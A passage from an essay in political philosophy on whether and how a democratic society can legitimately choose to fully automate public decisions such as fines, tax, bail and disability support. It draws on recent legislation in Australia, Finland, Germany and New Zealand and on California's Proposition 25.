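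Huq agrees that mercy is discretionary, and concludes that it can't support a right to a human decision, because nobody has a right to mercy. But a public can have good reason to provide mercy even though no individual can demand it. It could automate speeding fines and let an official cancel them on appeal, for example when a driver was taking an injured child to hospital. The driver loses little by waiting for that official. In bail cases, the chance of mercy has to come before the decision takes effect, because a defendant whom software has sent to jail loses her liberty while she waits.

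### Public reasons

People who live under public decisions have an interest in knowing the grounds for them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on work by the political theorists Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari. On their account, a decision is not democratically legitimate if the authority can't connect it to the relevant facts and rules in a way that the affected people can understand. Applied to automation, the argument is:

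1. A public decision about a person is legitimate only if it rests on reasons that connect the law with the facts of her case, and only if she can find out and understand those reasons.
2. A machine-learning system sorts people by their statistical resemblance to others, through calculations that neither they nor the officials can follow.
3. Decisions that such a system settles are therefore not legitimate.

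The argument concerns both the kind of reason behind a decision and access to that reason. It would be wrong to fine a motorist because she drives a model of car that statistics associate with speeding, even if the agency openly told her the reason. A bail score has a similar problem, because it measures how closely the defendant resembles people whom the police caught reoffending. A complete explanation would make the score accessible, but wouldn't make it a fact about what the defendant has done or intends to do.

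According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar argues that the public at large must be able to know how those in power govern and to challenge them. He argues that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

The best reply is that the argument concerns opaque systems, and a fully automated system need not be opaque. Suppose the tax-free allowance is £10,000 and the rate above it is 20 per cent. Someone who earned £30,000 owes £4,000, and she can check this herself. A driver fined for speeding can check the fine against the photograph, the recorded speed and the scale of fines. An official who reached the same results by judgement would be harder to check, because the reasons she gave might not be her actual reasons. For tax and speeding fines, the demand for public reasons therefore favours automation.

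Huq extends the reply to more complex systems. He notes that human decisions can be as baffling as a computer's to a defendant without legal training, and that the state makes many decisions without giving reasons, such as a police officer's decision to stop someone in the street. He also argues that machine decisions do have reasons behind them, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the target of the prediction. But the reasons for designing a system a certain way don't explain why it classed a particular defendant as dangerous. And if officials often fail to give reasons, that may only show that they should give them.

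When nobody can fully explain each decision, Abiri proposes three substitutes. An authority could publish stable principles stating what the system is meant to do and what it won't do, send short letters of reasons when the consequences are serious, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. Together these would help a disability claimant considerably, but published principles alone would not. Abiri's earlier article, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), concluded that even when a system follows a clear public document, the reasoning behind its individual decisions often remains inscrutable.

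A tool like Nevada's raises a different problem because it writes its own analysis of each claim. The claimant would get a letter with readable reasons, but they might not describe what produced the result. An agency can test this by changing a fact that the letter calls decisive and running the case again. If the result stays the same, the fact wasn't decisive. Few agencies could test a human official this way, so a generative system that consistently passed such tests might give more reliable reasons than the officials it replaced.

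Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari would let public bodies use machine learning if the decision to introduce it is public and reasoned, and if the bodies that hear appeals do not use it. These conditions are enough for a tax dispute, but for bail they have the same weakness as mercy on appeal, because the defendant would hear an intelligible reason for her detention only after it had begun. A court could avoid this problem by using a simple published scorecard with a few factors, which may predict less well than a complex model but which she could contest at once.

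### A right to a human decision

A right limits what majorities may do, so a right to a human decision would remove some domains from the public's choice. European law has recognised something like it since a French statute of 1978. The moral argument for it is:

1. The state owes each person respect as an individual, which includes listening to what she has to say about her case.
2. Only another person can listen in the required sense.
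3. The state therefore owes her a human decision whenever the outcome seriously affects her.
4. A public may not vote away what the state owes to each person, so it may not fully automate such decisions.

Shany (2023) studied how advocates of new human rights have justified them, and identified three elements: moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. Huq mainly criticizes the moral claims. He considers four possible grounds for the right and finds that none supports it in general.

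Accuracy doesn't justify requiring human involvement in decisions, because machines often make fewer errors than people in tasks that both can do, and human corrections don't reliably help. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment made the predictions less accurate overall.

The interests of the affected person are a more promising ground. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was found only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq argues that an agency can't offer review only to people like her. People with weak claims would appeal too, and who appealed would probably depend more on wealth and education than on the merits. Reviewers would reverse some correct decisions as well as some wrong ones. He thinks the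 better remedy is to repair the data, which would help everyone affected by the same fault. He adds that where the law fixes in advance which facts count, a claimant gains nothing by raising others.

That last point doesn't answer Taylor's case. A rule may specify which facts matter and still produce a wrong result if the software has those facts wrong, and she was the person best placed to notice the error. Correcting the data for later applicants would not have given her a home. Her case supports having a quick way to correct errors, whether or not the state owes everyone a human decision.

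Huq also questions whether human decisions respect people more. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her. Some people would prefer a machine. This is a strong reply to the premise that only a person can show the required respect, but it doesn't rule out letting claimants choose. The state could make a human decision a right that each claimant may use or waive, providing one to anyone who asks and automating the rest.

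The third ground Huq considers is the quality of the decision. To the objection that machines judge individuals by generalisations about groups, he answers that people do so too, and that nothing prevents a machine from using evidence about the individual. The last ground is the growth of state and corporate power. Huq shares that concern but doubts that scattered individuals could reduce such power by demanding human decisions one at a time.

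Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that protects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* welcomes the idea and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade with time. If it does, the political support that Shany lists would fade too.

Huq nevertheless sets limits that come close to the right he rejects. He thinks nobody should use machines where there is no suitable quantity to predict, or where a decision involves moral judgement. He counts bail and welfare decisions among those that machines could feasibly take, but both can involve such judgement. For example, deciding whether a disabled person needs help to attend a weekly choir depends on what a society thinks a decent life includes. A legislature could settle some of these questions by rule,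 and software could apply the answers. But Huq's own limit excludes full automation where the legislature leaves them to be judged case by case.

Other writers want to protect people by different means. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the existing right has failed at everything its supporters hoped for, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should foster human agency in other ways. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, which would allow automation as long as people can challenge the decisions.

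Whether the condition is enough depends on what a person loses while she waits. The state can refund a fine or an overpaid tax with interest, but it cannot give back a week in jail, and a disabled person who goes a month without a carer may suffer lasting harm. One solution is to automate only favourable decisions. Software could release defendants and renew support on its own, but a person would have to decide before anyone was jailed or lost support. Huq is sceptical of such one-sided review, because a judge may release someone whom the machine had correctly identified as dangerous. That risk is real, but no court has yet convicted the defendant, and she has a strong claim to a hearing before the state locks her up.

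### Losing the ability to reverse the choice

Later voters may want to return a domain to human officials and find that nobody remains who can do the work. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, gives a name to this kind of danger. As a moral objection, it runs:

1. A democratic choice of how the state makes decisions is acceptable only if later voters have a realistic chance of undoing it.
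2. A state that fully automates a domain loses the staff who made the decisions, and with them the skills that were never written down.
3. After some years, restoring human decisions would be so slow and expensive that later voters could not realistically choose it.
4. A public should therefore not fully automate a domain.

Suppose an agency automates its disability assessments, moves its 1,000 assessors to other work and stops training new ones. If 10 per cent of them leave the agency each year, about 350 remain after ten years. If each can train two newcomers over two years, the agency could then have more than 1,000 assessors again, ignoring further departures. After twenty years, only about 120 remain, and rebuilding would take around four years. If the agency had dismissed all its assessors at the start, it would have nobody to train newcomers.

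These figures are favorable to the agency, because they are based on the assumption that assessors keep their skills through ten years of other work. Hearing appeals would give people some practice, but only on cases that someone disputed. Crootof describes a plan in Estonia for software to decide claims of €7,000 or less, with appeals to a human judge. Judges under such a system might lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

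The best reply is that publics make many choices that are hard to undo, such as building a motorway through a town, and few people think democracy forbids them all. Human systems also resist change, because officials defend their jobs and habits. The premise that later voters must be able to undo a choice is too strong if it means they must be able to do so quickly and easily. A reasonable, weaker version is that the harder a choice is to undo, the more the present public owes to those who will inherit it.

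On that version, the objection sets conditions. The agency in the example could keep 100 assessors at work on a random sample of real cases. They would maintain their skills, check the software's results, and train others if voters changed their minds. The public should subtract the cost, about a tenth of the old payroll, from the savings it expects from automation. The agency should also own its data and keep a readable statement of the rules, so that it doesn't depend on one supplier to know how its own decisions are made.

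The need for such measures varies between domains. A police force could go back to having officers enforce speed limits fairly easily, because they still know how to stop a car. Tax officials would be harder to replace, and the state's revenue depends on them. Judges who no longer decided bail would still assess evidence and defendants in trials. Disability assessors could lose the most expertise, since much of it comes from visiting people and seeing how they live.

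### Decisions that fall mainly on a minority

Most voters pay tax, but few are on bail or receive disability support. When a majority automates decisions that others will face, the case for respecting its choice is weaker:

1. A majority may impose a burden on a minority only if it gives the minority's interests the same weight as its own.
2. Voters who don't expect to face a kind of decision have little reason to notice its costs, and they share in the savings from automating it.
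3. A majority vote is therefore weak evidence that anyone has given the minority's interests equal weight.
4. Such a vote alone cannot justify automating decisions that fall mainly on a minority.

Suppose a country has 30 million taxpayers and 300,000 people who receive disability support. Automating the assessments saves £60 million a year, or £2 for each taxpayer. It also wrongly cuts the support of 1 per cent of recipients by £5,000 each. These 3,000 people lose £15 million between them, so the country is £45 million better off. But a claimant might have to give up her carer for a saving that each taxpayer would hardly notice. The net figure doesn't show that the gains and losses go to different people.

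Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for a situation in which elites receive human attention while other people get automated approximations. The case studies are legal technology, where the well-off can pay for human representation, and content moderation, where platforms have staff review the posts of a select few. Public services could follow the same pattern if the state automated benefits and kept experienced officials for the tax affairs of the rich.

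Defenders of automation can reply that majorities also decide how minorities live under human systems. Voters who would tolerate careless software might equally tolerate underpaid and hostile officials. Racial disparities rose after American judges gained more freedom, which suggests that members of a minority may have more to fear from personal discretion than from a fixed rule. The objection is therefore about how the public makes the choice, and it applies to any cheap procedure that a majority designs for other people.

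This reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the need for safeguards. One safeguard is to ask whether the majority accepts the same degree of automation in its own affairs. Voters who would let software cut a disability payment without a person looking at the case should be willing to let it reject their tax deductions in the same way. Another safeguard is to give the affected group a formal say. If the group had a veto, it could block full automation entirely, and someone would have to decide who speaks for it. Some claimants want a quick answer and others want a visit. Letting each claimant choose a human assessment would respect both preferences, provided the agency helped less confident claimants ask for one.

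### How the objections apply to the four domains

The table shows how much force each objection still has after the replies. "Little force" means the objection gives no serious reason against full automation in that domain.

| | Speeding fines | Income tax | Bail | Disability support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role reversal** | Little force | Little force | Rules out automated detention | Condition: a person can make exceptions |
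| **Public reasons** | Condition: show the rule and the evidence | Condition: show the calculation | Rules out opaque models for detention | Rules out opaque models for refusals and cuts |
| **Right to a human decision** | Condition: human appeal | Condition: human appeal | Rules out automated detention | Rules out automated refusals and cuts that depend on judging need |
| **Irreversibility** | Little force | Condition: keep expert staff | Condition: judges stay in practice | Condition: assessors stay in practice |
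| **Burden on a minority** | Little force | Little force | Condition: safeguards for defendants | Condition: a formal say for claimants |

A public can therefore rightly choose full automation for issuing speeding fines and calculating income tax, if it provides clear reasons and human appeals. In bail and disability support, it can automate many favourable decisions, but a person should decide before someone loses her liberty or the help she depends on. The same test can give different answers within one domain. A tax office may leave the arithmetic to software, but a person should decide whether a taxpayer lied deliberately, because that is a judgement of blame, much like one made in a criminal trial.

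More capable systems weaken some of the objections. A system that can question a claimant and follow up on her answers can take account of facts that a form would miss. That weakens the argument that only a person can listen, at least where the point of listening is to reach a better decision. Better explanations would also meet part of the demand for public reasons, if tests showed they were true. In 2020, Huq thought that one limit he relied on, machine learning's weakness at questions of cause and effect, might disappear within a decade.

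The role-reversal argument doesn't weaken as machines improve. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez hold that it would justify keeping some human judgement even if machines produced better results by every measure. Greater capability also doesn't resolve the objection about minorities, because a system can apply an unfair rule accurately.

Full automation becomes harder to reverse as systems improve. The better the software performs, the harder it is to justify paying people to stay in practice, and the fewer voters will remember any other arrangement. Stone and Mittelstadt describe a related effect, embeddedness, in which people become less willing to reconsider an institution's legitimacy as it becomes part of daily life. If later voters are content with an automated system, it may have served them well, or they may only be content because they have never known an alternative.

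## What counts as a society having chosen automation

A society can be entitled to automate a domain without having chosen to. An agency can install software on its own initiative, or officials can gradually stop questioning a tool that was only meant to advise them. Either way, a machine ends up deciding cases, though nobody with the authority to choose that arrangement chose it.

A society has chosen to automate a decision domain if five conditions hold:

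1. A body entitled to decide for the society made the choice.
2. The body answered a question about this domain, not about technology in general.
3. It had a live alternative, meaning another arrangement that it could actually have adopted.
4. It had a true account of who would decide individual cases.
5. The society has a way back if it changes its mind.

A choice can meet all five and still be unjust. The conditions only settle whether the choice is the society's own.

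### Reasons for the conditions

A body is entitled to decide on automation when the constitution or a law gives it that power. For most state decisions, this means a parliament or the voters in a referendum. For a town's parking fines, it may mean the council. A software supplier has no such power, and neither does an agency that acts without legal permission, even if everyone would have agreed if asked.

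The question has to be about a particular domain because people can reasonably answer differently for different domains. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should use more AI may be thinking of tax returns, and may object to software deciding whether her brother can have a carer. Legislators or voters also need to be able to answer the question separately from other questions. If a bill combines automated fines with a tax cut, its passage may show only that legislators wanted the tax cut.

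One objection to requiring a live alternative comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher. Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man stays willingly, although he couldn't have left. Similarly, a parliament might be glad to automate a domain even if it had no other option. But an observer can't learn much about a parliament's wishes from a vote that would have had the same result whether or not it wanted automation. For example, if an agency dismisses its assessors in March and asks parliament in June whether software should replace them, parliament may vote yes only because claimants need to be paid.

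The account of who will decide has to include how much influence people will actually have over the decisions. Telling a parliament that trained staff will carry out the assessments isn't enough if those staff will enter answers into a program and can't change its result.

The list includes a way back because a society outlives the voters who made a decision. A woman who sells her house has chosen to sell it even if the buyer would never sell it back, but she made that choice herself. Twenty years after a society adopts an automated system, many of the people living under it will have had no part in adopting it. It is their choice only if they could end it and have left it in place. To end it, they need the legal power to repeal it and enough skilled people to run something else.

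### Drift

Drift occurs when an advisory tool comes to decide cases without any vote on whether it should. Suppose that when an agency introduces a tool, officials depart from its advice in 15 cases out of 100. The workload then doubles, and managers start requiring a written explanation for every departure. Five years later, officials depart from the advice in one case out of 100. The law still gives officials the decision, and no minister has proposed changing that. The rules in Poland's job centres likewise let staff decide, but staff hardly ever changed the software's profiles.

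A falling override rate doesn't prove a drift into automation, because the tool may have improved. A legislature could therefore authorise a tool as advice only, require regular tests with planted errors, and make the agency return for a new decision if staff catch less than a set share of those errors.

Australia's government removed human control over aged-care assessments more abruptly. The Support at Home programme pays for care that lets older people stay in their own homes. An assessor collects information about each applicant, and an algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool uses it to classify the applicant's level of need, which determines their funding. According to evidence to a Senate inquiry, reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to take away assessors' power to override the classification.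 The change took effect on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act.

iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had declined came out with a lower level of support, and that assessors couldn't correct this. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review.

The government did decide to remove the override, so this wasn't drift in the strict sense. But it made that decision as one detail of a large reform, and the main public argument about it began after applicants had started to receive results. In February 2026, an independent MP, Monique Ryan, asked in Parliament whether the reforms amounted to "robo aged care", alluding to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, replied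 that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as quoted in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026). This was true, because assessors supply the information the algorithm uses, but it did not address Ryan's complaint that experienced clinicians couldn't override the result.

In June the government announced a three-month review of the tool, but *Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that the review left out human oversight. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Senator Anne Ruston, championed the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill, which would return the final say to qualified assessors, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power* (2026). Under the bill, classification tools would have to support assessors' professional judgement, not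 replace it.

The Senate passed the bill even though the governing Labor Party voted against it. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Rae then promised the government would design its own new layer of human intervention. The opposition answered that only legislation could guarantee human review. In July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the features that may be undermining the programme's aims. In November, a cross-party Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*.

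The Senate's vote means that one of the two houses, having seen how the arrangement works, wants to end it. Australia has not yet chosen to restore human judgement, because the Senate can't legislate alone. Restoring it would take little practical change, since the assessors are still in their jobs and still meet the applicants, but it would be harder politically. The government was able to remove the override as part of its own reform package, whereas restoring it against the government's wishes requires a majority in both houses.

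### Germany, Finland and New Zealand

Some countries have written general rules on when an authority may leave a decision to a machine. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect in 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it for that kind of decision and the authority has neither discretion nor any margin of judgement.

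Section 35a therefore authorises nothing by itself. Someone has to make a further rule for each domain, as German legislators did for registering vehicles online, and so has to decide openly whether to automate that domain. However, a minister's regulation or a local by-law can count as a legal provision, just as an Act of parliament can, so a body that few voters have heard of may make the decision.

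German tax law allows fully automated tax assessments unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a designated field of the tax return. She can therefore opt out of full automation in her own case, whatever parliament decided for everyone else. This option adds little work for the state, because most people have nothing to write there.

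Finland automated administrative decisions before it had general legislation on the practice. The Finnish Tax Administration had already automated a large share of its decisions when, in 2019, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that this automation lacked the legal basis the constitution requires. Parliament's constitutional law committee also called for general legislation that year, and the resulting rules took effect on 1 May 2023.

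Under these rules, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The decision must follow processing rules that people wrote beforehand, which excludes systems that learn their own criteria from data. The person affected must be able to have the decision reconsidered free of charge, unless she got what she asked for. The authority must tell her that it decided automatically. It must also formally decide to put each automated procedure into use and publish that decision.

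The Finnish parliament was entitled to decide, and it had an accurate description of what it was permitting. It is less clear whether it chose automation for particular domains. Members who voted for the law could not have listed the decisions it would cover, because each authority works that out for itself. Parliament chose a method, which is to apply written rules and offer free reconsideration afterwards. That is probably enough to count as choosing automation for student grants with fixed income limits, where the rules leave little to argue about. The case is weaker where people disagree over whether a matter needs individual consideration, because the authority that wants to automate also makes that assessment.

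New Zealand legislated for automated decisions in a single field, social security. When the modernisation bill passed its third reading in May 2026, the minister, Louise Upston, said automated decisions would apply where matters are straightforward and don't require discretion. The New Zealand Government (2026) also said that the bill doesn't change who qualifies for help, and that it strengthens requirements to manage bias, ensure transparency and keep appropriate human oversight. In a note to editors, the government said that automated decision-making is not generative AI.

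Parliament therefore decided on automation in a bill largely about how the benefit system operates, after the government had announced the change in its 2025 budget. New Zealand comes closer to meeting the five conditions than a country whose agencies simply buy the software. However, it is doubtful that all the automated decisions are "straightforward". According to the ministry's description of its regular reviews, software suspends a payment when the claimant doesn't answer in time. Checking whether a form has arrived is simple, but deciding whether a claimant who was in hospital should lose her payment over it takes judgement. A member of parliament who heard only that software would handle straightforward matters might not have realised that these included stopping someone's income.

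### Australia's disability insurance law

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In 2026 Parliament gave the agency that runs the scheme wide powers to automate its decisions. The government introduced the bill on 14 May. Both houses had passed it by 19 August, and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS website. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as in force.

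Computers may now make what the law calls "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is valid. The agency's chief executive must first issue a "standard operating procedure instrument", a set of rules in the form of a decision tree. It specifies circumstances in which the answer is always yes and others in which it is always no. A computer must be able to establish objectively whether those circumstances exist. Any case that fits none of them goes to a person.

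The memorandum gives the example of a claim for assistive technology. The computer could approve it if the item costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and is consistent with the claimant's plan. Otherwise an official would decide. The chief executive exercises the discretion once, in advance, for every claim of that kind, and the computer does no weighing up of its own.

This is close to the Finnish method and narrower than the phrase "evaluative determination" suggests, but it still changes who decides. A decision tree written in advance cannot respond to unforeseen circumstances as an official with discretion can. German law avoids this problem by excluding discretionary decisions from section 35a.

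In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) of the University of Technology Sydney made the fullest case against the provisions. They knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let computers make discretionary decisions, and they warned that such a law must not be a "blank cheque". They would allow a computer to exercise discretion only where the result clearly benefits the person. They also cited the New South Wales Ombudsman, who holds that if automation stops officials from exercising real discretion, it conflicts with the statute that granted the discretion, and its results are unlawful.

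Parliament listed four sections of the NDIS Act for automation. They concern how plans group different kinds of support, how the agency pays for support, how people claim those payments, and the maximum prices. The minister may add any other provision of the Act by legislative instrument. If the provision calls for evaluative determinations, the minister must be satisfied that automating it is "appropriate". Brennan and colleagues conclude that the minister could in theory automate the entire scheme this way.

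The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing presents the short list as cautious. It left out sections where nobody had yet worked out how automation would operate, including the new method of setting people's budgets, and it was already considering the rules on age and residence. But if nobody yet knew how a computer would decide these matters, Parliament could not have had a true account of how it would. Brennan and colleagues argue that Parliament gave up its supervisory role exactly where it mattered. Their institute repeated the argument in an article for the university's website, UTS (2026), saying that when and how to automate should not depend on who is minister or chief executive at the time.

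Either house of Parliament can disallow the minister's instrument. Automation under the four listed sections could not begin until Parliament had voted for it, whereas automation under any section the minister adds goes ahead unless a house votes against it. This difference resembles the one Baum and Laux draw between a gate and a switch. Disallowance is a useful safeguard against choices that legislators notice and dislike. But because automation also goes ahead when they overlook an instrument, their silence is poor evidence that they chose it.

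Broad clauses of this kind have a long history in Australia. By 2024, Parliament had enacted 46 provisions that let computers make administrative decisions. Brennan and colleagues describe these provisions as ad hoc and say many lack any safeguards. The government has since asked the Attorney-General to develop a common framework. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that a private member's bill introduced by the independent MP Kate Chaney would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review compulsory across federal agencies. Such a law could improve every later choice about automation but could not replace those choices, because nearly anything could be automated and still be subject to a right of review.

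The payments system also raises the problem of the live alternative, because Parliament was hardly free to choose manual processing in mid-2026. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day, many already with the help of computers, and according to the memorandum, staff could not process that many by hand. At two minutes per claim, the work would take 22,000 hours a day, or nearly 3,000 people working seven and a half hours each.

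But Parliament could also have combined automated and manual processing by letting software pay claims and requiring a person to confirm each refusal. If the software flagged 2 per cent of claims for refusal and an official spent ten minutes on each, officials would review 13,200 claims a day. That would take 2,200 hours, or the work of about 290 people. The real refusal rate may be quite different, but Parliament could have used such an estimate to decide whether the protection was worth the cost.

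The public had two official descriptions of the provisions. The memorandum is well over a hundred pages long and discusses discretion at length. The fact sheet, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), refers to computer systems for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". This fairly describes most of the four listed sections, but the fact sheet does not mention that the minister could extend automation to the rest of the Act. Brennan and colleagues note that the agency denied that its new planning tool was an automated system.

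In the House of Representatives, the government added a requirement for the chief executive to publish each proposed decision tree at least seven days before making it. This gives disability organisations time to read it, but the amendment does not require the chief executive to take or answer comments. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises the government's later amendments. Those it lists cover subjects such as kickbacks, debts and round-the-clock care, and none concerns automation.

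The law contains some of what would be needed to reverse automation. Officials may still decide cases that a computer is permitted to decide, and the chief executive can replace a computer's decision that she considers wrong. The agency's annual report must describe the kinds of decisions she replaced. An independent reviewer will examine all the amendments in 2029, including their effects on access, outcomes and rights of appeal, although automation isn't listed as a separate item for review. But the law doesn't require anyone to keep a group of staff in practice at deciding claims unaided.

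Automation was also a small part of what Parliament voted on. The Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) lists it beside changes to fraud penalties, provider rules, pricing and planning. A senator who wanted to protect the scheme from fraud had a strong reason to vote for the bill, whatever she thought of automation. But the Senate could have removed the automation provisions by amendment, so senators were not completely forced to accept them with the rest. Although it paid little attention to the alternatives, Australia can fairly be said to have chosen automation for the four listed sections, but not for any that a minister adds later.

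### California's Proposition 25

In 2018, the California legislature passed Senate Bill 10, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Under cash bail, a defendant pays money to go home before trial and loses it if she fails to return to court. The bail industry collected enough signatures to suspend the law and put it to a referendum, Proposition 25. In November 2020, about 56 per cent of voters voted against the law, so it never took effect.

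The referendum could easily be described as a public rejecting algorithms in the courts. It had much that a collective choice needs. The voters were entitled to decide, the measure concerned a single domain, they had an existing system to fall back on, and the legislature could try again with a different law.

But the measure would have only partly automated bail. Judges would still have decided whom to detain until trial, using the risk score as one source of information. The score would have mattered most for people rated low risk, because court staff would have released most of them without waiting for a judge. So any voters who thought that a computer would send people to jail, or that a judge would look at every case, were mistaken. The ballot title described a "system based on public safety and flight risk" and did not mention scores or software.

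The measure also combined two issues, whether to end cash bail and whether to use risk scores. Some opponents wanted to keep cash bail. Others, including Human Rights Watch, wanted to abolish it but feared that the scores would reproduce racial bias and keep more people in jail.

Two imaginary electorates show how little we can learn from the vote total. In each, 44 per cent of voters want to end cash bail and use scores, so they vote yes.

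| | Electorate A | Electorate B |
|---|---|---|
| End cash bail, use scores (votes yes) | 44% | 44% |
| End cash bail, no scores (votes no) | 26% | 0% |
| Keep cash bail, use scores (votes no) | 0% | 46% |
| Keep cash bail, no scores (votes no) | 30% | 10% |
| **Total voting no** | **56%** | **56%** |
| **Total in favour of scores** | **44%** | **90%** |
| **Total in favour of ending cash bail** | **70%** | **44%** |

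In electorate A, most people oppose the scores and want to end cash bail. In electorate B, nearly everyone accepts the scores, and most people want to keep cash bail. The referendum result is the same in both, so it can't show which electorate California resembled more, though opinion polls might.

Later events confirm how little the referendum settled. Many Californian counties already used risk assessment tools, and the state was paying for a pilot programme that used them in more than a dozen counties. The no vote ended neither arrangement, so the tools stayed in use alongside cash bail, despite the voters who had wanted to stop the scores. In March 2021, less than five months after the referendum, the California Supreme Court held in the *Humphrey* case that courts may not keep people in jail solely because they can't afford bail. The ruling removed part of the cash bail system that other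 voters had wanted to save.

The vote stopped Senate Bill 10 from becoming law and withdrew the legislature's authorisation for that particular system, so officials could not claim public consent if they later built the same system by other means. It did not settle whether Californians accept risk scores in bail decisions, so neither side can cite it as a choice about automation. A ballot with two questions would have come closer to settling this. The first could have asked whether to end cash bail, and the second whether courts may use risk scores, with a sentence explaining whose release would depend on the score alone.

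### Approval in advance, or a general mandate

Green proposes a procedure for considering such questions separately, before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. In the first of two stages, the agency writes a report justifying its plan. It has to show that the use doesn't cross a "red line", for example by violating fundamental rights no matter how accurate the system is. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judging trustworthiness by rigorous tests and by openness about the code and data.

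Green would let the algorithm make most or all of the decision if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and would have people decide alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In the mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could bring in the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. An agency that plans to combine the two would have to test the combination, first on laypeople in a laboratory and then on the practitioners who will use it, and plan how to monitor them afterwards.

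In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body reviews it. The agency can't use the algorithm without approval. For cities, Green's model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018 for surveillance technology. A department there reports on the proposed use, its effects and the rules that would govern it. The city council then discusses the report at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests a version of American "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule takes them into account.

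The Cambridge model meets most of the five conditions. An elected council decides on one use of one technology, it can refuse, and the tests give it evidence about what the human reviewers will contribute. Having approval lapse after a few years would also help against drift, because the department would have to return with its monitoring results. Notice and comment is weaker because the agency that wants the algorithm also makes the final decision. Courts can check whether the agency responded to the public, but it can respond carefully to objections and still go ahead.

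Many governments would say they don't need a special procedure to automate their work. Voters elect a government to run the state, which includes deciding how departments do their work. Parliaments don't vote on whether clerks should use typewriters or spreadsheets. If software treats people badly, the opposition will say so and voters can change the government at the next election. Requiring separate approval for every system would also delay improvements that almost everyone wants, such as quicker payments.

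This argument holds for much automation, but it fails where a statute requires someone to use judgement. When a statute fixes a benefit at £80 a week for everyone over 67, parliament has already decided each case in substance, and it matters little whether a clerk or a computer checks the date of birth. But if parliament tells an official to fund whatever support is "reasonable and necessary", it has left part of the decision to a person's assessment of the case. A minister who hands that assessment to software has altered what parliament enacted, and a general mandate to run departments does not include the power to alter statutes.

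General elections are also a poor way to hold a government to account for one automated system, because voters choose between parties on taxes, hospitals, wars and much else, far more issues than Proposition 25 combined. Suppose 2 per cent of voters would change their vote over automated disability assessments. A government that is 10 points ahead can ignore them, because even if they all moved from the governing party to its main rival, it would still lead by 6. A separate vote on the system therefore matters more for a small group, such as disability claimants, than for a large one, such as taxpayers.

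In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) gives five objections to calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. The calls don't meet a real need for legitimacy, because much of AI involves no exercise of power that requires it. More participation would duplicate institutions that already govern. It also takes time and money, which itself leads to injustice. The public can overlook moral problems or create new ones. Finally, participation is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompt the calls.

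The objection about time and money applies most directly to Green's open meetings. A retired engineer can spend an evening at the city council more easily than a woman who depends on a carer to leave the house. If the council listens to whoever turns up, it may learn least from the people whose support is at stake. An agency could pay claimants to take part or visit them at home, but either would add to the cost.

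The objection about legitimacy has less force here. It may hold for a company's film recommendations, but a state that decides who gets a carer is exercising power by any definition. As for duplication, an ordinary parliament can meet the five conditions with an ordinary statute, provided that it names the decisions, describes who will make them and considers an alternative. This doesn't require new institutions or mass participation. Himmelreich himself wants to make existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic, and requiring agencies to have specific authorisation would do that.

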